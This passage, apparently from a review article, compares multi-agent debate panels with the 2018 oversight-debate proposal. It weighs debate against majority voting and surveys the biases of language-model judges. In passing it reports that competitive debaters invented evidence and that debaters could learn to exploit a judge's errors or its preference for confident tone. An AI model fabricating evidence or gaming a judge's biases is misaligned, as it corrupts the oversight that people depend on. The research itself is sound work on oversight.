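Despite these differences, several remarks in the 2018 paper anticipate multi-agent debate. For example, Irving and colleagues say that a trained debater answering a user's question could simulate debates to strengthen its answer. A panel does something similar, since it also uses extra computation on arguments to produce one better answer.

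The team also addresses the worry that systems trained by debate might perform worse than others because they must be able to argue as well as answer. They reply that coming up with reasons and counterarguments is a good way to think. They find it plausible that strong models would argue against themselves even without training to do so, and they describe human thought as "often insufficiently adversarial". Liang and colleagues make much the same complaint about self-reflection in language models.

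The 2018 paper also discusses debates with more than two agents. In one variant, a new pair of agents speaks at each step, and the judge decides which of the two made the better statement. An agent then has no reason to defend a lie or mistake that another agent made earlier. This relaxes the commitment premise, much as a panel does. But the judge has to evaluate statements in the middle of a debate, which can be much harder than deciding who won.

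It is therefore reasonable to see multi-agent debate as a test of the 2018 team's belief that arguing against an answer helps a system find a better one. But that belief is about how well systems reason. When the team discussed simulated debates, they assumed that the debaters had already been trained, and in their version with many agents, each pair still competes in a zero-sum contest. They did not suggest in any of these remarks that discussion alone would make a system honest.

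### When evidence about one kind of debate applies to the other

Chang and Geng treat the two practices as a single line of research. In their account, the 2018 proposal was that argument between agents could expose errors and improve truthfulness, and Du, Liang and their colleagues put this idea into practice. They then describe "fundamental limitations" in current implementations. They cite a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues as finding that debate often does worse than a strong single model, and a 2025 paper by Cemri and colleagues as showing that multi-agent systems often collapse to the majority opinion.

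Those may well be real problems for panels, but they are weak evidence against the 2018 argument. That argument is that debaters will be honest if they have trained against each other to win a judge's verdict, and Du, Liang and their colleagues did no such training. A majority opinion also has no special weight when there are only two debaters and the judge picks the winner.

Merging the two practices also affects how Chang and Geng describe their own method. They say it differs fundamentally from debate because it uses an independent evaluator, while debate relies on symmetric opposition. But the 2018 proposal has both opposition and an independent judge. Their evaluator does a different job from that judge, since it scores the quality of the reasoning instead of picking a winner, but its independence isn't new. Their experiments on misleading hints don't depend on this history.

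Two other papers from 2026 distinguish the practices in different ways. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) separates debates argued before a judge from methods that use "round-robin discussion and majority voting". It puts the work of Du and Liang in the second group, although Liang and colleagues use a judge. Kenton and colleagues distinguish using debate to train a model under a weak judge from using it to improve a finished model's answers. This distinction fits Liang's tit-for-tat form better, because the judge in that form helps to produce an answer and never supplies a reward.

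A finding can carry over when both practices depend on the same ability and the experiment tests it under similar conditions. For example, if copies of a model consistently miss a certain kind of error in one another's work, a critic based on the same model will probably miss it too, at least before training. If a language model judging a tit-for-tat debate favours the second speaker, developers should check for the same bias before using that model to give rewards. If panels do no better than a single model given the same computation, that is some evidence against the 2018 remark that counterarguments are a good way to think.

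The inference fails when it depends on a premise that the experiment left out. A panel has no opposed payoffs, so whether it does better or worse than a majority vote doesn't show whether such payoffs reward honesty. Evidence from oversight debate is similarly limited when applied to panels. If a judge who can't read a story decides better after hearing two debaters who can, the debaters have given the judge information. A panel of equals who have all read the story already has that information, so the result is weak evidence about whether discussion would help it.

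This standard also applies to experiments that are clearly about oversight. Elasky and colleagues' debates had a weaker judge but no training, and both sides could win because the critic could agree with the proposed answer. These debates can test whether a critic helps a judge decide correctly, but not whether opposed payoffs lead debaters to be honest. The team says differences in rules, tasks and judges make earlier studies hard to compare directly. They also say their explanation of when debate helps does not cleanly apply to debaters with assigned positions, and its use on tasks without automatic checks remains a hypothesis.

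The experiments by Kenton and colleagues include training and opposed payoffs, so they test much more of the 2018 argument. But their judge is similar in design and training data to the model it supervises. A human judge would have different blind spots from an AI debater, and the team warns that debates between people and far more capable systems might fail in different ways.

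## Whether discussion adds accuracy beyond a majority vote

Taking a majority vote among a panel's answers can improve accuracy even if the copies never read each other's answers. Suppose each question has two possible answers, each of three copies is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With nine copies, the majority is right 73.3% of the time.

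This gain disappears if the copies all miss the same questions, since a vote among them is then no more accurate than a single copy. Voting can even lower accuracy, because it makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, so that its average is still 60%. A vote among three copies raises accuracy to 97.2% on the first half but lowers it to 21.6% on the second, for an average of 59.4%.

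When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes, because the wrong votes may be split among several answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that if copies of a model answer independently, and the correct answer is more likely than any other, the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of copies grows. The guarantee is weak for small panels. If each copy is right more than half the time, the chance of a correct majority is at least 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²), where N is the number of copies and p is the accuracy of each. For three copies with 60% accuracy, this formula gives a minimum of 5.8%, while the actual chance is 64.8%.

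### What a fair comparison costs

A debate in which three copies of a model each answer once and revise twice generates nine answers, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote among nine answers. With the numbers above, a debate that reached 70% accuracy would beat a vote among three copies but lose to a vote among nine.

The main early objection to the 2023 results was that discussion might not add accuracy beyond a majority vote. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that debate did slightly better than a vote with the same number of copies, but clearly worse than a vote with the same number of responses. According to Choi and colleagues, *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit et al., 2024) found that debate did no better than advanced single-model methods and was sensitive to its settings. They also report that *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM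 Reasoning* (Wang et al., 2024) found that one well-prompted model sometimes did better than a panel.

Comparing a debate with a vote that uses the same number of answers still favours debate a little, because copies that revise their answers use extra computation to read the other answers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compares the two methods under a fixed budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If a copy reads a message of m tokens from each of n − 1 others, it has (n − 1)m fewer tokens for its own reasoning. Under the paper's assumptions, a vote is at least as accurate as a debate unless reading the other answers raises the maximum accuracy a copy can reach.

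### Copies that only count answers

Choi and colleagues also suggest why discussion might add so little. They represent a copy's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The chance that the copy gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the copy increases each answer's count by the number of copies, including itself, that gave that answer.

For example, suppose three copies of a model each start with three counts for the correct answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. Each copy answers independently, then reads all three answers.

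| Correct answers among the three | Chance | New belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 60%. On average, 60% of the answers a copy reads are correct, so adding them to its counts leaves the expected share unchanged. The same holds in every later round. A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money over a series of fair bets.

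The theorem is about the accuracy of a typical copy, not of the group's vote. In this example, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time on the first answers and 64.2% after one round of discussion. The vote becomes less accurate because copies that have read the same answers are more likely to be wrong together.

The theorem requires each copy's belief to equal the average belief of the copies it reads. This condition holds if identical copies all read one another. It can fail if each copy reads only some of the others, such as its neighbours in a ring of four, although Choi and colleagues expect the theorem's result to hold approximately in short debates. For panels of different models, they prove a similar result about the panel's pooled belief, provided every model reads every other and all start with the same total count.

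A more important assumption is that the copies in this model respond only to how many others gave an answer, not to their reasons, so a careful proof counts the same as a careless guess. Given that assumption, it isn't surprising that discussion doesn't change accuracy on average. The theorem shows that counting other copies' answers can't improve a copy's expected accuracy, but it leaves open whether reading their reasoning can.

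### What five copies did over five rounds

To test this, Choi and colleagues ran panels of five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, when every copy reads every other copy's answers. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and HH-RLHF asks which of two pieces of text is more helpful or less harmful.

| Test | One copy | Vote on first answers | Vote after 2 rounds | Vote after 5 rounds |
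|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| MMLU Professional Medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| MMLU Formal Logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% | 47.6% |
| HellaSwag | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% | 50.7% |
| Average | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

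The vote did better on average even though it used five answers and the two-round debate used fifteen. However, that average depends heavily on the two maths tests. On the other five, the two-round debate averaged 70.4% and the vote 69.1%. With the other main model, Llama 3.1 8B, the vote was ahead on those five tests by about the same small margin. The Formal Logic result is also uncertain, because the test has only 126 questions and the paper elsewhere gives 52.4% for the same debate, which would put the debate behind the vote.

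The comparison changes little with stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the majority vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the two-round debate scored 94.0%. With three copies of GPT-4, debate scored slightly higher than the vote on CommonsenseQA and slightly lower on arithmetic. When the team gave copies of the 7B model different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on the medical questions and the vote scored 82.4%, a difference of about five questions.

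The way researchers extract the final answers can change whether debate or a majority vote scores higher. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and the vote scored 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told each copy of the model to put its final answer in curly brackets, debate scored 88.7% and the vote scored 94.0%. Part of the apparent benefit of discussion may therefore come from giving a copy another chance to write its answer in a form that the grading program can read.

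The team also tracked the average accuracy of individual copies, which is the quantity in the theorem:

| Round | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Formal Logic | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0% | 77.4% | 49.4% | 82.3% |
| 2 | 48.8% | 72.7% | 44.9% | 82.8% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 72.4% | 42.5% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 48.6% | 72.9% | 41.6% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 49.4% | 72.9% | 40.5% | 83.4% |

Choi and colleagues describe these curves as "essentially flat". That description fits CommonsenseQA and the three tests left out of the table, but not Formal Logic, where accuracy fell in every round, by almost nine points in total.

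A martingale can move a long way on one question, but its movements should largely cancel out over many questions. Suppose the share of correct copies on each question typically changed by 30 points in a random direction between the first round and the fifth. The average over 126 questions would typically change by only 2.7 points. A nine-point fall would be unlikely, even as the largest among the seven tests. A better explanation is that on these questions, discussion led copies to give up correct answers more often than to correct wrong ones.

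Another problem is that the copies average only 54.0% on arithmetic in round 1, compared with 81.4% for a copy on its own. This suggests that round 1 comes after the first exchange. If so, the largest change happened before the curve begins. Some of this drop could be a formatting problem, but a theorem that predicts no expected change doesn't explain it.

The team's most direct test runs the next round of a debate five times from the same point and compares the average accuracy afterwards with the accuracy before. On Formal Logic, the 7B model went from 36.3% to 38.6%, from 40.0% to 41.0% and from 37.1% to 37.9% in three successive rounds. These changes are small, as the theorem predicts. But each copy in this test read only some of the others, so the result doesn't explain the steady fall in accuracy in the fully connected panel. The theorem seems to be a reasonable first approximation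 for several of the tests but a poor one for maths and logic.

Choi and colleagues then tried to make discussion favour correct answers. In one version, a copy that gives the correct answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. This raised accuracy on Formal Logic from 50.0% to 68.3% after five rounds, but it requires an answer key to identify the correct copies. The two practical versions use the majority's answer instead. In one, copies keep an answer that matches the majority's, and in the other, they sometimes switch to it. Both helped on average, but neither reached the 76.9% accuracy of a majority vote on the first answers in any of the arrangements.

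### Where discussion appears to help

Chen, Niu and colleagues argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) that the strongest case for discussion comes from panels of different models. In their main task, models decide whether an answer from GPT-4 contains an error, and different models tend to miss different errors. If a two-model panel could always side with whichever model was right, it would make 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better model alone, depending on the pair and the task.

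Chen and colleagues compare three sets of instructions for two debaters. Competitive debaters defend opposite positions before a judge, and consensus debaters revise their answers towards agreement. Collaborative debaters look for evidence the other has missed and back their claims with quotations that a program checks against the text. They also list possible flaws in their own claims and state their confidence. They debate only if their first answers differ. The judge is another copy of the first debater's model.

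They score each method with F2, which combines the share of real errors it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to the first. These are averages over ten runs:

| Method | GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini with Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Better model alone | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Competitive debate | 62.1 | 42.9 |
| Consensus debate | 82.1 | 76.9 |
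| Collaborative debate | 83.5 | 79.4 |

With two models of similar ability, collaborative debate gained 2.6 points over the better one. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse when paired with Mistral Small, which scored 62.4 alone, than it did without a partner. Self-consistency with 14 samples from one model used about as many tokens as collaborative debate but scored lower. A vote that drew on both models levelled off at about 82 after 28 calls. Comparing debate with this vote gives better evidence for discussion than comparing it with a single answer, because the vote also had access to both models.

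However, a method can raise its F2 score by flagging more responses. If 60% of the responses contained an error, a checker that flagged every response would score 88. On F1, which weights the two kinds of accuracy equally, collaborative debate barely differs from consensus debate when the two models are well matched, though competitive debate can still score far lower. In a single run with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, collaborative debate scored 76.3, consensus debate 76.1, the better model alone 74.9, a simple vote 74.3 and competitive debate 60.1. These results suggest that discussion without competition helps well-matched models slightly, but they don't show a clear advantage of collaborative instructions over consensus ones.

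On other tasks, the gains were less consistent. With two smaller models and 16 calls per question, collaborative debate scored 90.6% on GSM8K, and the better model with self-consistency scored 90.8%. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, collaborative debate scored 20.0% and self-consistency scored 13.3%, but the difference is only two problems out of 30, and collaborative debate scored lower with four or eight calls.

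Bao and colleagues compared ordinary debate with TrueMAD, in which copies write advice to one another. On AIME, individual accuracy rose from 23.1% for one copy to 27.7% after a single ordinary exchange without advice, a rise that the martingale theorem doesn't predict. When exactly one of four copies had the right answer, at least one other had it by the next round 25% of the time in ordinary debate and 55% of the time with advice. A vote would normally discard an answer that only one copy gave, so discussion can recover correct answers that voting loses.

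The accuracy of the group's final vote also rose, from 29.6% to 34.8% on AIME and from 52.9% to 56.7% on graduate-level science questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, individual accuracy on AIME was 62.9% after ordinary debate and 67.3% after debate with advice. But debate with advice takes 68 model runs per question, and Bao and colleagues did not compare it with a plain vote among 68 independent answers, so their results show that advice improves a debate but not whether a debate with advice is the best use of those runs.

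### Reasoning models and mixed panels in 2026

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a larger comparison, tested debate on 23 small models, with three copies of each model giving three answers each. Debate beat a single copy by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA, but it had no advantage over a majority vote among nine independent answers on any test. In ten panels of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stayed flat through round five. This suggests that most of the benefit of discussion comes from the first exchange.

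*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compared debate with voting in open models at matched budgets. Debate had a slight advantage on average, with many wins and losses that cancelled out. Discussion can therefore help a good deal on some questions even when the average gain is near zero, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

Models trained to write out long reasoning before answering change their answers less often in a panel. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested one such model, Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, which changed its answer in only 2.2% to 6.1% of cases, compared with 42% to 90% for models of similar size without this training. On a hard subset of MMLU, the panel's accuracy rose from 86.0% before discussion to 90.0% after it, while copies that only reviewed their own work reached 87.0%. But debate used 14.6 times as many tokens as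 a single copy, which scored 85.0%, so debate should be compared with a majority vote among about 14 answers.

On a harder version of GSM8K, debate reduced the share of questions on which at least one copy of the same model had the right answer from 75.0% to 73.0%. The share stayed at 75.0% when copies reviewed their own work. These results come from one small model and may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. The paper calls for tests with larger samples and more reasoning models.

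Mixing models from different developers has helped less than their different mistakes would suggest. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed panels only occasionally beat the best single-model panel. Zhang and colleagues reported gains in 2025 from mixing GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B, but *PACE* (2026) points out that they compared the mixed panels with single answers, not with a vote. In one of the four debate methods they tested, the mixed panel also did worse than a panel of GPT-4o-mini alone.

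Discussion may have a clearer advantage on tasks where copies can combine ideas instead of choosing among fixed answers. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), mixed panels scored 85.6 for quality on one creative task after debate and 79.2 after voting, though the debated results were less varied. These scores rate quality against a rubric, not correctness, so they are little evidence of whether discussion produces correct answers.

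### Making correct arguments count for more

In the example with three copies, whether discussion improves accuracy depends on whether the copies find correct or incorrect reasoning more convincing. Suppose reading a correct answer adds two counts and reading a wrong one adds one. After one round, a copy's expected accuracy rises from 60% to 66.3%, above the 64.8% of a vote on the first answers. If wrong answers add two counts and correct ones add one, expected accuracy falls to 53.5%.

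Several theoretical papers relax the martingale model in this way. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights each answer by its confidence and proves that expected accuracy then rises, provided that more confident answers are more likely to be correct. Making the first answers more varied instead raises the chance that at least one copy starts out right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique that each copy makes after reading the others. Accuracy rises if that critique favours the correct answer, which the paper uses training to achieve.

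*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) reports that Hu and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion from a different model. In their model, a response that strongly reflects the true answer makes the next round more accurate, and debate can beat a majority vote. This doesn't contradict Choi and colleagues, because their model gives every response the same weight, while Hu and colleagues' model lets a good response carry extra weight.

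Persuasive reasoning also can't spread a correct answer that no copy has found, though copies sometimes reach a new one while revising. *When Debate Helps* (2026) treats the martingale as a baseline, finds that real debates can depart from it, and reports larger gains when the first answers included more correct proposals for the panel to adopt.

The 2018 argument for debate relied on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would give honest debaters an advantage. When the models on a panel aren't rewarded for winning, the outcome depends on which arguments already tend to change their answers. The mixed results above suggest that, for current models, this sometimes slightly favours correct answers and sometimes doesn't.

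The martingale theorem has almost no implications for oversight debate. When two debaters defend opposite answers, a judge who only counted answers would see one vote for each and learn nothing. If a judge decides more accurately after the debate, the improvement must come from what the debaters said. Oversight experiments with assigned positions therefore test whether arguments favour the truth more directly than panels do.

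Chen and colleagues' poor results for competitive debate are more relevant. They found that debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, and that a judge as capable as the debaters did much worse than it would have alone. This is a reason to be cautious about prompting models to win. But the experiment didn't test the full 2018 argument, because nobody trained the debaters and the judge had at least as much information as they did.

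Chen and colleagues also prove that competition alone does not guarantee improvement, because there is always an equilibrium in which the judge learns nothing from the debaters' messages. Their model treats debate as cheap talk, meaning that debaters face no direct penalty for a statement, whether it's true or false. In the 2018 game, a false statement can make a debater lose, because the debate narrows to a point that the judge can check. The proof is therefore most relevant to subjects where the judge has no such check. The team presents it as a worst case that is compatible with the 2024 experiments in which debate helped a judge.

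Voting also can't replace oversight debate, because rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority would reinforce errors that most of its answers share. But whether debate is used for oversight or to improve accuracy, it should be compared with alternatives that use a similar amount of computation. A judge model that reads a long debate uses far more computation than one that answers alone, so the judge without a debate should be allowed a similar amount, for example by taking a majority vote among several of its own verdicts.

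## Language models as judges, alone and in debating panels

An LLM judge is a language model that grades answers or decides debates. Researchers use these judges for three purposes, and a judge that is good enough for one may not be good enough for another.

An LLM judge can grade benchmark tasks that have no answer key, such as writing a travel blog post. The benchmark score is an average over many answers, so a single mistake has little effect and random mistakes largely cancel out, but a consistent bias remains. If the judge scores long answers higher, wordy models rise in the rankings, and developers who rely on those rankings have a reason to make their models wordier. Such grades soon appeared in public rankings such as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), which listed scores from GPT-4 next to votes by people and results on MMLU.

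An LLM judge can also choose the final answer in a multi-agent debate, as in Liang and colleagues' translation experiments. If the judge chooses wrongly, the user gets one wrong answer, possibly after a debater had found the right one.

In research on oversight debate, an LLM judge often stands in for a human supervisor who is less capable than the debaters. If the judge makes different mistakes from people, an experiment may mislead researchers about whether debate would help people, and debaters trained on the judge's verdicts can learn to exploit its errors. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when it judged debates, whereas people who read the same debates were underconfident. The model also favoured longer arguments, even when they were less persuasive.

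### How a single model grades

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of LLM judges. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the model has to write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two models' answers, then picks the better one or calls a tie. The team ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. They also had the judge score answers one at a time. This needs fewer runs when there are many models, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models.

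Fifty-eight people, most of them graduate students, compared answers from the same six models to check the verdicts. The table shows how often two judges agreed on the answers to the opening questions.

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Two random judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The well-known claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time comes from the first row, which includes only 859 of the 1,343 votes used to compare GPT-4 with people. Agreement rose from about 70% when the models being judged were evenly matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. GPT-4 predicted a person's preference about as well as another person did, but the 80% figure mostly reflects the easier comparisons.

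A judge's preference also doesn't measure a model's knowledge. When the team trained a small model on about 3,000 selected conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its MMLU score only from 35.2% to 37.3%. They concluded that a little training can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly.

### Biases in the judge

Zheng and colleagues looked for three biases:

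- Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. GPT-4 preferred an answer by GPT-3.5 to one by Vicuna when GPT-3.5's came first, then preferred Vicuna's when the team swapped them. In a test with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time. An early version of Claude did so only 23.8% of the time and chose the first answer in 75% of cases.
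- Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers, even if they are no better. The team took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude rated the padded answer higher in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.
- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and the gap for Claude was 25%. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so the team could not establish that the bias was real.

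A fourth weakness, which matters more for debate, is that GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a maths problem that it could solve when asked separately. It called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, though it often copied the mistake it had just read. The best method, which left 3 failures, had GPT-4 solve the problem without seeing the answers and then grade them with its own solution in view. Reading someone else's argument can therefore make a judge less accurate than it would be alone.

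Later work suggests that these biases persist but have become harder to predict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on lengthened answers. Three preferred the longer version, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. When the longer answer really was more complete, all five usually chose it. A developer who corrects for length bias without first testing the judge could therefore make its verdicts worse.

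Swapping the order of the answers, the standard remedy for position bias, can also make judges less accurate. On a set of deliberately misleading pairs, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and significantly lowered the accuracy of two other models.

*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found all three biases in models that judge answers about pictures as well as text, and length swayed them more than order did. The judges also tended to score their own outputs higher, which is further evidence of the self-preference that the 2023 study could not confirm. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) adds that LLM judges reward a confident, authoritative tone even when the content is wrong. This would be a serious fault in a debate judge, because a dishonest debater can adopt that tone.

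### ChatEval: several personas grade together

People who need reliable ratings often ask several raters and combine their views. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, tried the same approach with language models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Copies of one model each receive a different persona, such as a member of the public or a critic, along with a question and two answers to it.
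2. The first persona says what it thinks of the two answers.
3. The next persona reads those comments and gives its own view. By default there are two personas, and each speaks twice.
4. The personas give their verdicts or scores, and the system takes a majority vote or an average. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus.

In one example, the personas compare two lists of tips for dealing with stress. One persona prefers the second list because it has more detail. Another agrees but points out that the first is more concise, and a third considers the two lists equally valuable. The panel ends with a tie, which was also the human raters' verdict.

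The main test used 80 open-ended questions, each answered by both ChatGPT and Vicuna. Three people had rated each pair of answers, and the table shows how often each system matched their majority verdict.

| Model | Single judge | Two identical personas | Two different personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53.8% | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4 | 61.3% | no result | 63.8% |

A ChatGPT panel with identical personas did no better than a single ChatGPT judge and worse than a panel with different personas. Panels with different personas beat a single judge by five questions with ChatGPT and two with GPT-4, and either gain could easily be chance. With each model, the panel was also only one question ahead of FairEval, which uses a single model and corrects for the order of the answers. The three people each matched their majority verdict between 68.8% and 76.3% of the time, so even they often disagreed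 about which answer was better.

Later accounts have made the gain sound larger. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, reports that ChatEval improved correlation with human judgment by roughly 10–16% over single-agent prompting. Those figures come from a second test, on dialogue replies, and compare the panel with another team's single-judge method, G-Eval. Compared with ChatEval's own single judge, the panel raised GPT-4's average correlation with human ratings from 0.658 to 0.684, or about 4%, and ChatGPT's from 0.544 to 0.552. A correlation of 1 would mean the system ranked the replies exactly as people did.

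### Prosecutors with nothing to win

Other systems give language models courtroom roles. *CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) uses a grader, a prosecutor and a defender. As Yu describes it, the grader first scores a piece of text. The prosecutor argues that the score is wrong or points out problems with the text, the defender answers on the text's behalf, and the grader then revises the score. Kumar and colleagues report large improvements over earlier methods on two standard tests of agreement with human ratings.

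This setup has two opposed sides and a separate judge, so it looks much more like the 2018 game than ChatEval does. But as in Liang and colleagues' tit-for-tat debates, the two sides oppose each other only because their prompts tell them to. The prosecutor isn't rewarded when the score goes down, nor is the defender when it goes up.

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2024) is a little closer to a contest. Two advocates each defend an assigned answer, a judge scores both after every round, and three jurors vote at the end. The advocates see the earlier scores and feedback before they argue again, so an advocate that is behind can try a different argument. But the scores only add information to the prompt and don't train the advocates.

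### Less consistent verdicts after the first exchange

A panel could cancel out its members' biases or reinforce them. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simplified version of ChatEval that has one judge and one critic. The judge scores two answers and explains why. The critic, whose prompt encourages it to disagree, comments on this and gives its own assessment. The judge then keeps or revises its scores. After three rounds, the judge's latest scores decide the result.

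The team adopted its tests from *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a catalogue of judge biases. Each test changes one thing in the prompt and checks whether the verdict stays the same:

- swapping the two answers
- making the second answer longer without improving it
- adding a claim that most people prefer one of the answers
- asking the models to work through the task themselves before they judge.

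The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, in nine pairings of judge and critic. The table shows the share of unchanged verdicts on 480 pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions, averaged over the pairings.

| Change to the prompt | Before debate | After 1 round | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 79.1% | 70.3% | 70.5% |
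| Second answer longer | 72.9% | 65.3% | 65.8% |
| Claimed majority view | 74.6% | 70.6% | 71.4% |
| Reasoning first | 81.9% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

Consistency fell in the first round for every pairing and every change, and two more rounds did little to restore it. The size of the fall varied a lot. Before debate, 77.2% of the distilled model's verdicts stayed the same when the answers were swapped. After one round, 59.4% did with DeepSeek-V3 as the critic, and 75.4% did with Llama.

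Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. Debate clearly made verdicts less stable in their tests, but their measure counts any change of verdict, whatever caused it. Two runs of the same debate can end in different verdicts because one early sentence differed, even if the order of the answers doesn't affect either model's judgment. The largest average fall in stability was in the test where the models are told to reason first, and a change of verdict there may be an improvement. Repeating each debate with an unchanged prompt would show how much of the fall is ordinary variation.

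Another result does point to the critic's own bias. GPT-4o-mini's consistency after a swap fell from 79.3% alone to 64.8% with an ordinary copy of itself as critic. When the team instead used a critic altered internally so that the order of the answers could not affect it, consistency rose to 83.1% after three rounds.

Combining separate judgments was safer than debate. In a second design, several models judged independently, and another model then chose one of their judgments or wrote its own. Consistency was usually within about two points of a single judge's, but with four judgments to draw on, GPT-4o-mini's consistency after a swap rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on a second set of 439 pairs.

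### A strict judge outweighs a lenient one

Consistent scores can still be inaccurate. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared a panel's scores directly with human scores for 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries of news articles. Human raters had scored each text from 1 to 5 on several criteria, such as organization or relevance.

The same model played both members of the panel, a strict judge and a lenient judge. In the essay prompts, the strict judge had to assume that the essay had flaws and give no more than 3 without specific evidence of quality, while the lenient judge had to recognise strengths and give at least 3 unless there was an obvious flaw. After scoring separately, each judge read the other's scores and reasons and could revise its own, four times in all. The final score was the average of the two judges' scores.

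The table shows results averaged over six models. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the human scores, which gives extra weight to large differences.

| Arrangement | Essays: mean score | Essays: error | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | | 4.29 | |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 0.644 | 3.94 | 0.682 |
| Two neutral judges in debate | 3.25 | 0.733 | 3.96 | 0.687 |
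| Strict and lenient judges in debate | 2.90 | 0.935 | 3.83 | 0.813 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 0.973 | 3.67 | 0.884 |
| Lenient judge alone | 3.57 | 0.582 | 4.23 | 0.498 |

Averaging the strict and lenient judges' separate scores would have given the essays about 3.15. After debate they received 2.90, so the discussion moved the panel towards stricter scoring. One plausible reason is that almost any essay has some flaw a strict judge can point to, and the lenient judge's instructions are to accept criticism of real flaws.

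The panel gave lower marks and also ranked the texts less accurately. Its rank correlation with the human scores fell from 0.504 to 0.424 on essays and from 0.458 to 0.409 on summaries. The lenient judge had the smallest error, possibly because the human scores were high, but it ranked the texts less accurately than the neutral single judge.

Results varied widely between models. On essays, debate between a strict and a lenient judge more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's error, from 0.518 to 1.207, but barely changed Gemma 3 27B's. A larger Qwen model did better on both tasks with two neutral judges than alone. With a smaller Qwen model, the strict and lenient judges' essay scores started a full point apart. After one exchange, the judges almost agreed, but their scores were far below the human ones.

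Song and colleagues had suspected that each judge was anchoring on the other's scores, but when they hid those scores, the average error rose further, to 1.040 on essays and 0.994 on summaries.

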